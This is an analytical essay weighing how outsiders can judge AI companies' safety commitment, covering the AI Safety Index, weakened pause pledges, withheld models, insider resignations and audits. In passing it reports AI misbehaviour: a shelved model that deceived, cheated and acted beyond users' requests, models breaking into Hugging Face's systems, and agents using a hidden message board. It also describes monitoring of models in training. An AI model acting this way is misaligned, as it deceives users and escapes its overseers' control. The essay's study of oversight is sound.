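Testing models has the advantage that a company can't improve its result by publishing more documents, as it probably can in the Index. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it relies mainly on public information, can't easily tell poor disclosure from poor practice, and has to assume that official reports are true. For example, it can't assess how much companies spend on protecting their models from theft, because they rarely say. It also warns that its method may undervalue safety culture.

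Answering the institute's survey appears to be closely linked to a company's score. The five companies that answered, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai, also have the five highest scores. If answering had nothing to do with the score, the chance of this match would be 1 in 126. The correlation between answering and the overall score is 0.78, compared with 0.59 for leaders' warnings.

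So whether a company filled in a questionnaire predicts its rating better than whether its leader talks about catastrophe. There are at least three possible reasons:

- Companies with good practices have more to gain from describing them.
- The answers gave reviewers evidence of good practices that they couldn't have found elsewhere.
- Answering the survey is itself one of the 37 indicators. So is endorsing the superintelligence statement, which the institute organised.

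xAI had answered in every earlier edition. This time it didn't, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. But the reviewers also criticised it over reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of children, so the missing survey can't be the only reason for the fall.

Disclosure can expose a company to criticism. OpenAI was the only company to disclose when outside testing took place relative to its own internal use of a model, saying that outside testers finished only after a period of broad use within the company. The institute then recommended that OpenAI assess risks before broad internal use. Companies that said nothing about the timing avoided that criticism.

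Rewarding disclosure is also reasonable up to a point, because a company that publishes its test results lets others find mistakes and is easier to hold to its promises. But as a measure of commitment, the overall score would underrate a careful company that publishes little and overrate one with a good policy department. Chinese companies may be affected most, since binding regulations and official standards shape much of what they do, while American companies tend to publish voluntary policies. The institute gave its reviewers a summary of the Chinese rules to reduce the problem.

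### A halo around some companies?

The Index's grades could be subject to a halo effect, because the reviewers knew which company they were grading and had a page of its leaders' quotations in front of them. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described this effect in 1920, after noticing that army officers who thought well of a man tended to rate him highly on everything, from physique to intelligence. If Amodei's warnings made a reviewer think Anthropic was responsible, that impression could also raise its grades for governance or risk assessment. Leaders' statements would then predict the ratings even if they didn't predict what companies do.

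The published grades are compatible with a halo effect. Across the nine companies, grades for information sharing have a correlation of 0.93 with grades for safety frameworks, but only 0.79 with grades for current harms, where reviewers could rely more on test results and incidents. This pattern would be expected if general impressions mattered more where reviewers had less hard evidence. But a well-run company might be good at many things, and with so few companies the difference between the correlations could be chance.

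One reviewer, David Krueger, initiated the public statement on extinction risk that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all signed, and he might think better of people who share his concern. But he has also called AI companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous" on the Future of Life Institute's website, so he is hardly a lenient judge. Musk's warnings also did little for xAI's grade. If reviewers do favour companies whose leaders voice concern about AI risk, this probably affects the gaps between companies more than the general level of the grades.

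The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders can't check how much the reviewers agreed. Publishing the grades without names would let them check. A better design would have one panel grade leaders' statements and a second panel, which hadn't seen those statements, grade everything else.

The framework scores are easier to check, because SaferAI published its reasons for all 780 of them. However, SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates that came third out of twelve. The researchers disclose this, but anyone would find it hard to be neutral about a document their own organisation had worked on.

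### How many companies would a proper test need?

Fixing all these problems wouldn't add any companies to the Index. The 0.67 threshold for nine companies comes from the formula that researchers use to test whether a correlation *r* among *n* companies could be chance:

*t* = *r* × √(*n* − 2) ÷ √(1 − *r*²)

With nine companies, the correlation *r* has to exceed about 0.67 to pass the usual 5% significance test. This threshold is 2.36 ÷ √(2.36² + 7), where 2.36 is the approximate value that *t* has to exceed.

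That is the result a study would need to obtain. How likely it is to obtain one depends on the true strength of the link. A true correlation of 0.5 between leaders' time and companies' commitment could shrink to about 0.27 because of measurement error. A standard approximation for the number of companies needed to detect a correlation *r* is

*n* = 3 + ((1.96 + 0.84) ÷ arctanh *r*)²

Here 1.96 corresponds to the 5% test and 0.84 to an 80% chance of passing it. Arctanh stretches the correlation scale so that chance errors roughly follow a bell curve. For *r* = 0.27 it equals 0.277, so *n* is about 105. An observed correlation of 0.27 would be significant with just over 50 companies, but that is too few for planning a study, because if the true correlation is 0.27, about half of all studies that size would observe a smaller one.

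Far fewer than 105 companies build the most advanced AI, and only twelve had published a safety framework when SaferAI did its scoring. Even with perfect measures and a true correlation of 0.5, a study would need about 29 companies.

If the true correlation is 0.27, a study of nine companies would have only about a 10% chance of finding a significant result. It would have about a 25% chance of finding a negative correlation, which would wrongly suggest that companies whose leaders spend more time on safety are less committed to it. Any significant positive correlation it found would be at least 0.67, about two and a half times the true value.

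Later editions of the Index will add very little to a comparison between companies. Nine companies graded four times would produce 36 rows of data, but Anthropic in July is much the same company as it was the previous December, with the same founders and many of the same policies. Repeated grades can, however, show whether one company's score falls after its leader's role changes.

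## Promises, spending and delayed releases

There are too few leading AI companies for a convincing statistical test, but an outsider can still examine what each one has given up for safety. It may have promised to stop under certain conditions, spent money on safeguards, or turned away revenue. Any of these can be a far bigger sacrifice than a few hours of the chief executive's week. They are good evidence only if a less committed company wouldn't have done the same and outsiders can verify what happened.

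### Pledges to pause

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's original promise that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models improved faster than its safeguards.

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with narrower promises. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic will delay a "highly capable" model in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk of catastrophe, in which case Anthropic must do at least as well. Otherwise it "would strongly consider" a pause.

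Four companies have weakened pledges of this kind, according to the Future of Life Institute. The table compares their wording.

| Company | Earlier pledge | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause training if safeguards fall behind (2023) | Delay only if it has a clear lead or all close rivals have strong safeguards (2026) |
| OpenAI | No release if the risk after safeguards is above "medium", and no further development if it is above "high" (2023) | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but OpenAI may adjust them in response to rivals (2025) |
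| Google DeepMind | Put release or development on hold, or add other precautions, if a model reaches a warning level before safeguards are ready (2024) | Release once "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable (2026) |
| Meta | Stop developing models with critical risk, and don't release those with high risk (2025) | The chief AI officer or a senior colleague may ask for more tests or safeguards, or approve release (2026) |

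Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk. That history matters less here than for the institute's grades, because anyone can compare the old and new documents.

Anthropic has given the longest explanation of its change. It argues that if one company paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". In its announcement of the new policy, Anthropic (2026) added that tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had moved slowly, and that no company could meet the strictest security standards without government help. One executive told TIME that unilateral promises made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.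 A board member preferred flexibility to a binding commitment, but the old promise was valuable to outsiders because it was binding.

OpenAI's reason also concerns rivals, because their releases can change how much risk a new OpenAI model would add. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards only if the overall risk of severe harm doesn't rise, it publicly admits the change, and its safeguards remain more protective than its rivals'. Hassabis has suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators, although that may not be why his company changed its framework. Meta's reason is unclear.

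Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, a research organisation, had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, even under its old pledges. They note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company's first framework allowed an exception in an "extreme emergency", and that the second extended this to any case in which a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. They came to think that admitting the limits was better than keeping a promise Anthropic wouldn't follow. Anthropic also kept its existing safeguards. Still, releasing a model without adequate protection would have been embarrassing under the old pledge, and would now be much less so.

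The new pledge may already have been tested, but on the public evidence it didn't require a delay. "Highly capable" roughly means AI that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that helps to double the pace of AI progress. In November 2026, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for such progress, based on what it expected from future models. But Epoch AI, a research group, found that month that OpenAI's best model was roughly level with Anthropic's, so Anthropic had no obvious lead. There is also no strong public evidence that every close rival has contained the risk.

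OpenAI's framework had a clearer effect in August 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* that the company had announced it "cannot rule out" critical hacking ability in its forthcoming Astra model and had slowed the model down. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It released Astra that month with stronger safeguards. The framework allows this because it requires safeguards for such a model, not a permanent ban.

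By then OpenAI had also begun to change its safety rules, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The changes OpenAI described would add requirements, but outsiders can't easily hold a company to a standard that changes while a model is being tested against it.

California now requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so having one no longer distinguishes a committed company from one that only obeys the law. OpenAI (2026) published an additional framework in May to show how its practices meet this law and European rules. Because breaking a promise can now also break the law, cautious lawyers have a reason to make promises vaguer. This explanation for vaguer promises fits Anthropic less well, because it handles most of its legal obligations in a separate document.

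Mission statements are even vaguer. The one in OpenAI's tax filing for 2024 left out the word "safely", which had described how its AI would benefit humanity. OpenAI says the new wording serves the same goal. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports the view of Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University, that the company was putting profit ahead of safety and that its boards would now be harder to hold to account. He may be right about accountability, but the mission statement had never stopped a launch, so changing it is weak evidence of how OpenAI will handle the next one.

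### Keeping the promises that remain

In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores these companies, and one that joined later, on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 52%. For protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

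Like the AI Safety Index, the study can't distinguish poor security from good security that a company doesn't disclose. Many of the promises were also easy to satisfy formally, since they covered only models more powerful than the best available in 2023.

OpenAI's high score doesn't cover its promise of computing power to its Superalignment team, because that promise wasn't one of the eight. A company can therefore score well on a list of public commitments while breaking its most expensive promise, if the list leaves that promise out.

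After the first year of its framework, Anthropic listed several cases in which it had fallen short, and the list is still on its website (Anthropic, 2026). One round of tests finished three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. Few companies volunteer this sort of information, so the disclosure counts in Anthropic's favour.

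Less reassuringly, Anthropic responded to the late tests by extending the interval between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. In May 2025, the month it first applied its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, it also narrowed the security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, arguing that the threats in question didn't call for protection against them. Both changes may have been sensible, but a company can avoid breaking promises by revising them whenever they become awkward. Anthropic has issued nine versions of the policy since 2023, five of them between February and July 2026.

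Anthropic now promises that a third party will review about once a year whether the company followed its main procedures. These reviews will be useful, but the reviewer won't judge whether the procedures made anyone safer.

### Staff, computing power and research

A company that takes safety seriously should be willing to pay for it, but outsiders can learn very little about what companies spend. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, Z.ai reported at least ten technical staff in its safety centre. OpenAI and Anthropic described their safety teams by subject, without comparable headcounts in their published answers on those teams.

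Even full figures would be hard to compare. Z.ai's centre works on immediate product safety, such as stopping users from getting around a model's restrictions. Anthropic's safety teams also study what happens inside models and how to keep future systems under control. Someone who counted only people doing that research might find no safety staff at Z.ai. Reorganisations can also change the count. After OpenAI merged its safety and research groups, it could have reported a larger or smaller safety staff without anyone changing jobs.

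Research papers are easier to count. The institute's reviewers credited Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind for their research records and support for outside researchers, but found that none of the three had an explicit strategy for controlling very advanced AI. Papers also help companies recruit, and a company may keep its most useful safety work secret. A long publication list is therefore better evidence that a company employs capable researchers than that it will act on their advice.

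The best current figure for computing power comes from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI expanded its automated monitoring of models during training and testing. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity being monitored.

The 20% for monitoring is a share of the computing power used by the monitored activity, not of OpenAI's total. If that activity used a tenth of the total, monitoring it would use only about 2% of the total. The Superalignment promise was also for 20%, but of all the computing power OpenAI had secured at the time, so the two commitments could differ greatly in size.

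Even 2% would be expensive for a company that size. But monitoring also protects OpenAI from lawsuits, stolen data and agents that damage its own systems, so a company that cared only about money would probably pay for some of it after a public break-in. Readers of OpenAI's announcement also can't check the estimate.

Time spent testing is ambiguous in the same way. In April 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentioned reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, then in charge of preparedness, replied that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance". Automated tests can cover more ground in less time, so a shorter review isn't necessarily a worse one. OpenAI's safety teams still reported directly to Sam Altman at the time, so if the shorter reviews reflected weaker commitment,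 anyone judging by his direct oversight would have missed it.

### Models held back

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn’t quite meet the bar". It had shown high levels of deception and would go beyond what users had asked without checking with them, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

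OpenAI gave up a model that it expected to be much better at working without human help, but it still had new models to sell. Gangwar (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. OpenAI therefore lost roughly a month of sales of a better model, as well as the work it had put into the cancelled one.

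OpenAI had commercial reasons to accept that loss. Customers don't want a deceptive agent, and another incident could have been extremely expensive while the company was preparing to sell shares and state attorneys general were investigating it. Jain's explanation may still be true, but these reasons make it more likely that a less committed company would have done the same.

OpenAI confirmed the decision only after The Wall Street Journal had reported it, so it probably didn't shelve the model for publicity. Outsiders could confirm that the model never went on sale, but they had to rely on OpenAI and unnamed sources for how badly it behaved.

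The pause in August is harder to check because outsiders could not observe it. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped one kind of training, in which models learn by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company later proposed that all leading developers accept shared limits. The proposal may be sincere, but a company that has just slowed down also benefits if its rivals have to slow down too.

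OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, said that stricter requirements were slowing the company's releases. OpenAI had still released three models in September. These are consistent, because a company can delay each model and still release several close together.

Anthropic held back a finished model for longer. In April 2026 it decided that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at hacking for general sale, and gave it only to selected organisations, to help them secure their own software. The model had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and could write working attacks for as little as $50. About two months later, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with more safeguards.

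Anthropic gave up two months of open sales of its best model. The delay was publicly visible, and the chosen organisations could see what the model did. But announcing that a product is too powerful to sell is also good advertising, and Anthropic would have faced legal trouble if criminals had used the model to attack a hospital. It may also have lacked the computing power to serve everyone. The danger wasn't merely a marketing story, because Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, though the practical gain in finding them was less clear.

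Days after Fable 5 came out, the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension on national security grounds, and OpenAI's Sol model later faced similar restrictions. To a customer, a model the government has blocked looks much like one its developer has withheld, but only the decision to withhold is evidence about the developer.

### The Pentagon contract

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to give the US military unrestricted use of its models, because it was concerned about autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans. It lost a contract worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon also declared the company a risk to its supply chain, which threatened Anthropic's business with defence contractors.

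This is probably the most convincing sacrifice of the group. The main facts came out during a public dispute, when the Pentagon had every reason to contradict anything untrue. The refusal also didn't improve Anthropic's product for the customer it lost. It may have pleased employees and members of the public who dislike military AI, but Anthropic couldn't have been sure that this would make up for angering the government.

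However, the contract concerned how a customer would use the models, not whether Anthropic would delay a dangerous one. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in the same week that it stood up to the Pentagon, so either decision alone would have given a badly incomplete picture of the company.

Outsiders can verify that Anthropic refused the contract terms, but refusing them didn't mean the company knew how the military used its system. When interviewers later asked Dario Amodei, its chief executive, about a strike that had reportedly killed around 120 children, he conceded that he didn't know how the system had been used. He maintained that its use didn't cross the company's red lines, because a human had made the final decision.

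### Who can stop a release?

A company can hold back one model because its chief executive is worried at the time. Rules about who decides on releases, if people follow them, are a better guide to what the company will do when the chief executive is less worried.

| Company | Who decides | Who can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve some decisions |
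| OpenAI | Its leadership, after advice from the Safety Advisory Group | A board committee can reverse the decision |
| Google DeepMind | An unspecified "governance function" | No board committee named |
| Meta | The chief AI officer or the director of alignment and risk | The board oversees compliance, but its power over releases is unspecified |
| xAI | Nobody named | Nobody named |

According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company's Safety Advisory Group reviews reports on what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. The group then makes recommendations on whether the model is safe enough to release. But under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership "can approve or reject these recommendations". The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove this right.

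There is a case for letting OpenAI's leadership overrule the advisory group. Somebody has to be accountable for the final decision, and a group that could never be overruled might block a useful model because of a remote danger. The group also consists of OpenAI leaders, so letting it decide wouldn't make the decision independent. The board's Safety and Security Committee is the stronger protection, since it can reverse the leadership's decisions.

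A group may never use its formal powers, though. If the advisory group asked for GPT-6.1 Astra to be shelved and the people responsible for sales objected but were overruled, that would show that OpenAI's safety staff have real authority. The decision would be little evidence of that authority if everyone agreed that the model was a poor product.

Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who choose some of the company's directors, must approve any decision to proceed that depends heavily on the argument that rivals pose greater risks. This check is useful because a company in a race would be tempted to use that argument as an excuse. For other decisions, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer share their reasoning with the board and the Trust, but it isn't clear that either body can veto the decision.

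Anthropic also recommends that, once AI can do most AI research, developers should have controls that even a chief executive can't get around. This is meant for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to adopt such controls if other developers don't.

### Are these better evidence than hours?

Some of these signals are better evidence than a chief executive's time, but the advantage is smaller than the sums of money suggest. As a guess, 60% of companies committed to safety would shelve a model that behaved like GPT-6.1 Astra, and 25% of other companies would do so to protect their business. If so, the news that OpenAI shelved the model should raise an even chance that it is committed to safety to about 71%. That is barely higher than the 67% in the earlier example of a chief executive who verifiably spent a tenth of the week on safety.

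Refusing the Pentagon's terms is a stronger signal. If 30% of committed companies would refuse and only 5% of others would, a refusal raises the probability that a company is committed to safety from 50% to about 86%. Accepting would lower it only to about 42%, because most committed companies would also accept. Most companies never face such a public choice, so the strongest evidence is rarely available.

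Pledges to pause are a worse indicator of how seriously a company treats safety. Four companies with quite different records have all weakened theirs, so the weakening doesn't help distinguish between them. Spending might be a better indicator if companies reported it in the same way, but for now outsiders know little more about OpenAI's safety budget than about how Altman spends his time.

Large sacrifices still have a practical advantage over hours because some of them are public. Outsiders can't check how Amodei spends his week, but they could see that Mythos wasn't for sale. If companies published their leaders' hours, the figures would be most useful where the rules give the leader the final decision, as they do at Anthropic. xAI names nobody as responsible for approving a release, so it would be hard to know whose hours to ask for.

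## Accounts from insiders and outside inspections

Employees of AI companies can see much that outsiders have to guess, such as which warnings reached the chief executive and what happened next. In September and October 2026, an Anthropic employee and an OpenAI employee resigned and publicly explained why.

### A resignation at OpenAI

David Robinson helped draft OpenAI's safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. He left after three and a half years, and on 3 October The Atlantic published his essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". According to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), he argued that AI companies, including OpenAI, weren't being "nearly careful enough" and needed safeguards more like those in nuclear power and aviation.

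Some of the essay is first-hand observation. Robinson writes that the company "sprints from one launch to the next", and he oversaw 12 safety reports, so he should know how rushed the work was. 新智元's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese article that paraphrases the essay at length, gives two more examples. To his knowledge, Robinson never met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft in the air or reactors from melting down. In another failure, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's monitoring software raised an alarm about a model in training, but nobody stopped the run until two and a half hours later.

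His main conclusion, which he infers from these observations, is about iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his view that this "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures grow as systems become more capable. He is surely right that a company can't learn from failures without having some, but it is much harder to judge how bad the next one will be, even for an insider.

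OpenAI told Reuters that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and it had backed this up by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra earlier that week. But the example also fits Robinson's description, because OpenAI discovered that the model was deceptive only after training it. In OpenAI's favour, it found the deception through testing before selling the model.

Boaz Barak, a Harvard professor who also works at OpenAI, raised a different difficulty, according to 新智元. He said aviation learned from painful accidents over many decades, and AI is developing too fast to learn that way. His point weakens the comparison with aviation, but it gives little support to trial and error. AI companies could also adopt some of aviation's practices without decades of crashes. Airlines collect reports of near misses so that everyone can learn about a problem one crew notices. With a similar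 system, OpenAI's leaders might have learned about the agents' hidden message board before the July break-in.

Robinson calls his colleagues smart, hard-working people who "try to make good choices" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). If he is right, people can spend all their time on safety and still take too little care, because the schedule is too tight and they lack the right experience. The same could be true of a chief executive. News reports of the essay don't mention any claim about how much time Sam Altman gave to safety, and Robinson's complaint would make sense however much he gave.

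### A resignation at Anthropic

Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. In September, after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, he announced that he was leaving the industry and wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly."

Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Coxon thought both companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he didn't call it fake. By Coxon's account, researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies shouldn't make this decision alone.

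Coxon is one of the few people who have worked at both companies, and he criticised them together. Anthropic has founders in safety posts and a chief executive who says he spends up to 40% of his time on culture. OpenAI's chief executive had given up direct oversight of safety six months before Coxon's criticism. If those differences had a large effect on how the companies behaved, we might expect Coxon to have mentioned it. But he was judging both companies against what he thought the danger required, and they could have fallen short of that by very different amounts. As a pretraining researcher, he may also have seen little of how leaders made safety decisions.

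Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon's claim about what researchers believe was correct, and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". These were his personal views, not the company's position.

Hubinger stayed at Anthropic, so he and Coxon seem to have agreed about much of the danger but disagreed about what to do. An outsider can therefore learn less about Anthropic from Coxon's resignation than from Hubinger's reply, because Hubinger defended the company's effort while admitting that it has no plan, which a loyal employee would rather not admit.

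OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is a similar example. In a September essay, he called for coordinated limits on AI development when safety can't keep up, and argued that companies hadn't solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed. Mink notes in *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown* that the essay came days after OpenAI launched Astra with confident claims about the model's alignment. Pachocki evidently gives safety some attention, but that didn't stop the launch, and he may not have wanted to stop it.

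### Leave or stay?

On 8 October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, the deep learning pioneer who led the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published a post titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

There is a reasonable case for his advice. Safety researchers make a company's products more reliable and improve its reputation, which helps it raise money and build more powerful models. If they can't change the decisions that matter, they may be helping the company do what they object to. They also get used to the company's assumptions and acquire shares in it. If they leave, they can speak more freely, advise governments and work on problems that no product team needs solved. If enough of them left together, the company might have to slow down.

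People who stay at an AI company can argue that someone less careful would replace them. They can also see unreleased models, object to a bad test before launch and tell an inspector where to look. Insiders built OpenAI's monitoring of its agents, which outsiders could not have done.

Whether a safety researcher stays or leaves probably depends on how much real authority they have. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate's knowledge matters only if the boss relies on it. A researcher whose objection has delayed a launch has a good reason to stay, and much more reason than one whose objections have changed nothing in three years. Hours with the chief executive are a poor test of authority here too, since a researcher could have a friendly meeting every week and lose every argument.

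Bengio's advice would also make resignations less informative to outsiders. A safety researcher who quits now may have seen something alarming, but if safety-minded people left every leading company on principle, their departures would no longer help to tell the companies apart. The companies would also lose the people best able to notice a broken promise.

### Who speaks and who keeps quiet

People who quit and write essays are likely to be more worried than the average employee, more confident that they are right, and better able to afford time without work, so they are not a representative sample of staff. Happy employees rarely publish essays saying so, and unhappy ones may have good reasons to keep quiet.

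Suppose, with invented figures, that two companies have 1,000 employees each. At the careful company, 50 employees think it is reckless, and 4% of them say so publicly. At the careless company, 400 think so, but they fear losing their jobs and shares, and only 0.5% of them speak out. Each company then has two public critics, so counting critics would make the companies look equally safe.

Safety staff can't resign in protest from a company that has no real safety team. Reviewers for the AI Safety Index found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, so a lack of protest there would be weak evidence that the company takes safety seriously.

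Companies can use financial pressure to keep insiders from speaking. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, although he thought it would cost him about 85% of his family's wealth. Altman apologised after the report, and OpenAI said it wouldn't take anyone's shares back. Two months later, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its own severance agreements had included promises not to criticise it, and said it wouldn't enforce them.

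Kokotajlo's refusal was a costly signal of his sincerity. Most later critics have risked less, and some readers of Robinson's essay said that anyone who quits an AI company for reasons of conscience should disclose how many shares they own and have sold. That would be useful to know, but neither wealth nor sincerity determines whether a critic is right. It seems more sensible to ask whether a claim can be checked. OpenAI's records could confirm or refute the claim that "the run continued for two and a half hours after the alarm," but not the claim that "the culture is broken."

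Shares may have even more influence on employees who stay. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell stock to the public in the autumn of 2026, so an employee who damaged the company's reputation could lose a lot of money. That makes Hubinger's reply to Coxon more convincing.

### Policies for raising concerns, and three dismissals

OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024. In summer 2025, the Future of Life Institute reported that OpenAI was the only company in its index to have published its full policy. OpenAI would therefore have ranked first on published policies, even though it published its own only after the scandal over shares.

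Two years later OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026), the researchers say the company punished them for being outspoken about safety, while OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information.

ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) adds detail to both accounts. OpenAI had brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Korbak said OpenAI told him it fired him for the way he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on making sure AI systems can still be monitored. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.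 He believes OpenAI dismissed all three because they put safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but didn't say what information the three had mishandled. Joshua Achiam, who had left the company in July, argued that the nature of that information was the crucial point. He didn't think safety researchers should be free to reveal technical secrets, but he wanted to know what kind of information could justify such a drastic step.

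The public evidence doesn't show who is right. A company with valuable secrets has to enforce its rules, and some people who care about safety will break them. But even a justified dismissal can frighten other staff if the company doesn't explain it. An employee who hears only that a colleague lost his job after talking to inspectors will probably tell the next inspector less. The three researchers said they feared this effect and urged OpenAI to keep its promise to allow outside safety monitors inside the company.

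OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was working more with outside testers, according to Constantin. That may be true, but the firings may still make those testers less effective. A written policy on raising concerns can't show whether the additional work with testers outweighs the effect of the firings.

### The missing surveys

An anonymous survey of all staff would not rely on the few who speak publicly. Hospitals and factories have used such surveys for decades to measure safety climate. No leading AI developer appears to have published one. Dario Amodei says he replies to worries that Anthropic staff raise in surveys, so the company does ask some relevant questions, but outsiders don't know what the surveys ask or how the answers have changed.

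Canadian senior managers answered a questionnaire about their chief executives' commitment to safety, and AI companies could use it with little change. An outsider would learn more from answers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind than from their leaders' diaries, because the questions are about what leaders do when safety conflicts with something else.

A small survey can be enough. If an independent body chose 100 employees at random and all of them answered, its estimate of the share who felt safe raising a concern would usually be within about ten percentage points of the true figure. The estimate would be less reliable if the company chose the participants, or if frightened employees declined to answer.

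Staff departures can distort even a perfect survey. If 40 of 100 safety staff are worried and 20 of the worried ones quit, the worried share falls from 40% to 25% even though no one feels better about the company. Any published survey should therefore include the number of people who left and, ideally, their answers.

### What METR found at Anthropic

Inspectors have weaker personal reasons than employees to flatter or attack a company, and they can sometimes see its internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the increase probably came from AI helping with research. That month METR reviewed the risk report Anthropic had published in August and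 found it had understated this acceleration.

The error matters because Anthropic's safety framework has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI progress. A company that underestimates the acceleration may apply the relevant safeguards too late. The underestimate can be honest, since the pace of research is hard to measure and an August report can quickly go out of date. But a reader who had only the company's own report could not have noticed the problem. Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold in an amended securities filing on 10 November, five days after METR's estimate.

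Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. This concern is legitimate, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could undermine safety. But the redactions mean that the public has to trust METR's judgement instead of checking it.

METR also needs companies' permission to inspect them, which might make it reluctant to offend them. It is reassuring that METR publicly criticised Anthropic's report, and that Anthropic gave it enough access to do so. A company with much to hide would be less likely to grant that access, so cooperation with inspectors is a modest signal of commitment to safety, and a better one when the inspectors are free to publish unwelcome results.

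METR's findings concerned the pace of research and the accuracy of a report. They didn't cover how Anthropic's founders spend their time, and it isn't obvious that they should have, because a chief executive could have spent 20 hours reading the August report and still approved an estimate that was too low.

### What a full audit might examine

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes broader and more regular checks. Brundage used to lead policy research at OpenAI. The paper defines an audit as rigorous checking by a third party with deep and secure access to non-public information. Auditors would verify a company's claims about safety and security, and compare its systems and practices with relevant standards. They would examine the company's governance and safety culture as well as its models.

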